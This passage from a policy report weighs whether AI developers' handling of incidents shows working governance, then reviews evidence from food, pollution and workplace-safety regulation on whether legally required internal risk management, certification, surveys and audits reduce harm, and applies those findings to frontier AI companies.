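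The companies' response can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that their governance worked. Both told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. Under OpenAI's response plan, teams investigate the cause of an incident and decide whether to report it to the authorities. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to develop procedures for incidents, including for pausing training. A pause is stronger evidence of working governance than a disclosure, because a company that pauses loses time while its rivals keep working. Companies also have other reasons to disclose, since the law requires reports of serious incidents and an organisation whose systems have been attacked may make the matter public anyway.

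Both readings could be partly correct, since a company can fail to prevent an incident and then handle it well. But a good response would be little evidence of whether staff felt able to warn their managers beforehand. The following facts would help decide between the readings.

| Question | Answer that suggests governance failed | Answer that suggests it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone warn about the tests? | Staff gave a warning and managers ignored it, or staff were afraid to speak. | Managers had acted on earlier warnings, and nobody had foreseen this problem. |
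| Who approved the tests? | Nobody with a risk role had reviewed them. | The responsible executive had reviewed them and had good reasons to approve. |
| Did the safety team have enough resources? | It had asked for more people or time and been refused. | It had received what it asked for. |
| Who noticed the problem first? | An outsider did. | An employee did, and the report reached the board quickly. |
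| Who ordered any pause? | Executives did, after pressure from outside. | A risk officer or committee did, under the company's own rules. |
| What changed afterwards? | The company added technical safeguards but left responsibilities as they were. | Safety staff gained authority, people or a direct route to the board. |

The question about warnings is the most important for risk culture and the hardest for an outsider to answer. If the records contain no warning, either nobody saw the danger or somebody saw it and kept quiet. Confidential interviews with the people who ran the tests could show which, but an ordinary compliance review probably could not. The yearly outside reviews that Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could have confirmed that the right person approved a test without asking whether the approval was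 sensible.

xAI, which was not one of the two companies, has written the most relevant rule. After a serious event, it "may" carry out a post-mortem that considers whether changes to systemic factors, "for example, safety culture", could have prevented it. OpenAI makes a similar promise, to hold a retrospective "if needed", but does not mention culture. Neither company has to publish the result. A published post-mortem that listed each warning, its date and the reply would give outsiders a much better basis for choosing between the readings than an account of new technical safeguards.

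## Do legal duties to manage risk internally change behaviour?

Nobody has measured whether a law that requires a safety framework makes a frontier developer safer. The best evidence comes from factories, food plants and building sites, where governments have required or rewarded internal safety planning for decades.

### Rules about planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule. A *technology-based* rule tells a firm which equipment or method to use. A *performance-based* rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of emissions. A *management-based* rule requires the firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them. It may also require the firm to follow the plan, but it leaves most of the plan's content to the firm.

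American meat processors have worked under such a rule since the late 1990s. Each plant must identify its hazards, find the points in production where it can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. The regulator provides examples but lets the plant choose the limits.

Most provisions on roles and culture in AI texts are of this kind. Under California's SB 53 and Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, a developer decides who is responsible for risk and writes it down. Measure 8.3 goes further because it concerns attitudes, but the company still chooses how to promote a healthy risk culture.

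Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based rules to be most useful when the regulator cannot easily measure the harm and firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single method suits them all. Frontier AI meets the first condition and, because the technology changes quickly, probably the second. The main argument for letting a firm plan its own controls is that it usually knows more about its risks than any inspector does. This gap in knowledge is also the main danger, because the firm can leave out a hazard that an inspector would be unlikely to find.

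### When a firm will plan, and when it will follow the plan

Coglianese and Lazer set out the firm's incentives in a simple model. Planning costs the firm *C*. Carrying out the plan brings a net payoff *M*, which may be negative and which the firm learns only after planning. Without any law, the firm plans if the expected payoff, *E(M)*, is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* is greater than zero.

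| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does the plan turn out to pay? | What the law must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness about the planning to stop the firm hiding what it found |
| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to plan how to use less of them but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because many of the projects saved money.

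Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common, and a frontier developer considering an expensive safeguard seems to fit it. The developer would bear the whole cost of a month's delay for further tests, while much of the benefit would go to the public.

The model also shows how enforcement can discourage a firm from looking for problems. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to gain $1 million. *E(M)* is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to plan. A developer could reason the same way about whether to ask its testers if they are afraid to object.

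### Poor compliance and safer meat

The early record of the American food rules is mixed. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Department inspectors were in the plants continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review every plan.

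The Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor about once a year. On about half the visits, the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

Yet the meat became safer. Coglianese and Lazer report that the share of samples containing Salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These comparisons over time have no control group, so changes in farming, cooking or medicine may explain part of the improvement. Still, the declines suggest that the plans were more than paperwork.

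### Planning laws and toxic chemicals

State pollution laws allow a better comparison, because only some states adopted them. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants during a period when 14 states required firms to plan how to control toxic chemicals. Plants under these laws reduced their total toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their operations to create less pollution in the first place.

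This design avoids the usual problem with voluntary programmes, that the firms that join may already be the careful ones, because the law covered careful and careless plants alike. Differences between states could still distort the result, for instance if the states that passed these laws also put pressure on polluters in other ways. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also uses differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect releases.

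Whether a legal duty to manage risk internally changes behaviour depends heavily on the inspector, as a Californian workplace law shows. Since 1991, the state has required every employer to maintain a programme for preventing injuries and illness, and inspectors must check it at every safety inspection. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012) reports that inspectors have cited employers for breaking this rule more often than any other in almost every year since.

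Mendeloff and colleagues found that injuries later fell only at businesses that inspectors had cited for breaking the rule's more specific requirements. Mendeloff called the effects "real, but not very large" in Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), and blamed their small size on inspectors who checked only the written document. The firms had not volunteered, but the citations still may not explain the whole drop, because inspectors chose which firms to cite and a firm with unusually many injuries in one year will often have fewer in the next anyway.

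Since 1994, Pennsylvania has instead rewarded firms that have a certified safety committee of managers and workers with 5% off their workers' compensation insurance (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010, *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*). In an earlier working paper, the same researchers concluded that the programme probably prevents injuries where firms carry it out, but that too few complied for it to have an overall effect.

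### Do certified firms have fewer accidents?

Studies of safety certificates have to account for the fact that firms choose whether to seek certification. The most useful studies concern OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard since replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required firms to have certain processes but did not specify the results they had to achieve.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this difference from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced injury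 and illness cases by 20%.

In Spain, firms in more dangerous industries were the most likely to seek OHSAS 18001 certification. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of which had the certificate.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
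| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms had more fatal accidents, and this was the only statistically significant difference. The certificate is very unlikely to have caused the additional accidents. Building firms, for example, have more fatal accidents than accountancy firms and more reason to want a certificate. The survey cannot show how many accidents the certified firms would have had without certification, so it provides little evidence either way about the certificate's effect.

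Canadian researchers used matched comparisons like the American one. In British Columbia and Alberta, injuries serious enough to cause time off work fell by 12 to 14% more at certified firms than at others, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). There was no such effect for less serious injuries or in Alberta's programme for firms with ten or fewer employees.

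*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) followed 1,680 firms that joined a programme in Ontario just before or during the pandemic. It paired each firm with one of similar size, industry and injury history that had not joined. The study found no significant effect on total claims for injuries and illnesses that caused time off work. When COVID-19 cases were excluded, claims fell by 9% more among the first year's participants than among their pairs, and by 11% more among the second year's. The reduction was 19% in manufacturing, but the study found no clear benefit in construction or healthcare.

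Excluding COVID-19 was reasonable, because nobody had designed the programme for a pandemic. But the result that includes COVID-19 may be more relevant to AI, because a developer's worst risk may also be one that its existing procedures did not anticipate.

Matching controls only for differences that researchers can observe. A new chief executive who cares about safety might seek a certificate and also replace dangerous machinery, and researchers would then attribute the machinery's effect to the certificate. The better-designed studies suggest that internal safety systems often reduce injuries by roughly 10 to 20%, but have little or no effect in some industries.

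### Structures for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organisations may respond to a vague law by creating symbolic structures, such as an office or a policy, that show attention to the law without changing daily work. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec called the result "cosmetic compliance". Such a structure may do harm if a court or regulator accepts it as proof that the firm has obeyed the law.

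California's workplace inspectors have accepted a document as a safety programme. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe a similar risk with certificates, which firms under outside pressure may seek mainly to look legitimate. If so, a developer with a bad reputation could have more reason than its rivals to obtain a certificate or announce a new committee.

The presumption of compliance in Measure 8.1 of the Code is somewhat vulnerable to this objection. Unless officials ask what the people in the required posts do, a chief risk officer whom nobody consults will count as much towards compliance as one who can delay a launch.

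### What a survey can prove

Staff surveys may provide evidence that an organisation chart does not. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure *safety climate*, the shared view among staff of how seriously their employer takes safety, and meta-analyses have linked better scores to fewer accidents. This link is a reason to take surveys seriously, but it does not establish that a better climate prevents accidents. Accidents can also lower scores, since workers who recently saw a colleague injured will probably rate their employer lower. Surveying the same workplaces repeatedly and counting only later accidents reduces this problem but does not remove it, because workplaces that were dangerous before a survey tend to stay dangerous after it.

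Studies that question employees also have a volunteer problem. Employers that let researchers question their staff may be more open than those that refuse, and the employees who reply may differ from those who don't.

A survey that works for researchers may work less well for a regulator. Managers and staff don't have much to gain from a particular answer in an anonymous academic study, but if a low score could bring an investigation, managers have a reason to coach their teams. Staff may also answer in ways that protect the company, particularly if they own shares in it. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues consider third-party data more reliable than organisations' own reports, partly because people give answers that make them look good.

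This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. Managers have no motive to lower their scores, so a bad score remains strong evidence even when a good one has become weak evidence. An official could use surveys to decide which company to question first, without treating a high score as proof of a healthy culture.

### Indicators, informants and auditors

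One reply to these objections is to use several indicators at once, since a company will find it harder to manipulate all of them. Safety audits of construction firms in British Columbia offer some support for this. Firms that scored 96 to 100% had clearly lower injury rates than firms that scored the minimum of 80%. Six of the audit's 14 elements, notably incident investigation and hazard assessment and control, accounted for most of the difference, so a longer list of indicators is not necessarily better. The researchers could identify the useful elements because they had injury records to compare them with.

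Another weakness is that firms write their own records, and protecting people who report problems helps with this. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food rules who warned that firms had little reason not to falsify records unless the law protected whistleblowers. For example, an engineer who attended a launch meeting can tell officials that the minutes omit her objection. SB 53's protection for testers who report therefore also helps officials check a developer's written records.

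Outside assurance means that someone who did not design the plan reviews it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the firm pays the auditor, the regulator may have to check the auditor too. They also point out that a firm's decision to decline a voluntary audit can be informative. If most large developers in California eventually hire a credentialed auditor, officials will have a reason to look first at those that have not.

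Internal audit, which Jonas Schuett proposed for AI companies as part of the three lines of defence, mainly helps the company's board. Auditors can tell directors that a safety procedure exists only on paper, which is useful if the directors did not know. Audit helps much less when the directors are content with a procedure for show, because the report need not leave the company.

### From factories to frontier AI

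Some of this evidence is encouraging for frontier AI. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* that certification improved safety at 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly *coupled*, so that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. Running thousands of AI agents in a shared test environment fits that description. In the Ontario study, the benefits were also clearer at larger firms, and most frontier developers are large.

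The small number of developers also makes supervision easier. The Code's drafters expected at most 15 companies to have models with systemic risk, and even with that many, the AI Office's safety unit would have more than two officials for each. Those officials could read every framework closely, which the food inspectors could not do for thousands of plants, but they would need to know enough to recognise a weak test.

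AI developers have less financial incentive to manage these risks well than factory employers do. An employer in Ontario or Pennsylvania pays for workplace injuries through its insurance, and the programmes there added a rebate or a discount. An AI developer pays no comparable premium that rises when its testers are afraid to speak. It therefore has less reason to make its plans work when nobody is checking, and the effects measured in factories may overstate what the same duties would achieve at an AI company.

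With so few developers, it is also very hard to tell whether the rules work. The Canadian researchers could detect a 10% difference because they had many firms and a steady flow of injuries. If a law reduced serious AI incidents from five a year to four, nobody could tell the drop from chance. Reported incidents might even rise at first because staff felt safer reporting them. Bennear's method would not help much either, because a chemical company's plants in different states fall under different laws, while a large AI developer covered by the laws of California, New York and Illinois has one framework and one set of models. Smaller developers outside the main duties would be a poor comparison, since they build different models with fewer people.

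Researchers could still examine whether the duties change decisions by comparing, before and after a duty took effect, how long testers had before each launch, how often a written objection delayed a launch, and how quickly managers answered internal reports. Companies hold most of these records, so the AI Office or an Illinois auditor would be better placed to do this than an academic. A change in these figures would show that behaviour had changed, but not necessarily that models were safer.

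The Department of Agriculture had a similar problem, and it supplemented plans by testing the meat for Salmonella and E. coli and setting limits for both. Government testing of frontier models could serve the same purpose. If outside testers repeatedly found dangers that a developer's own evaluation had missed, officials would have evidence, independent of the company's own documents, that its internal controls were inadequate.
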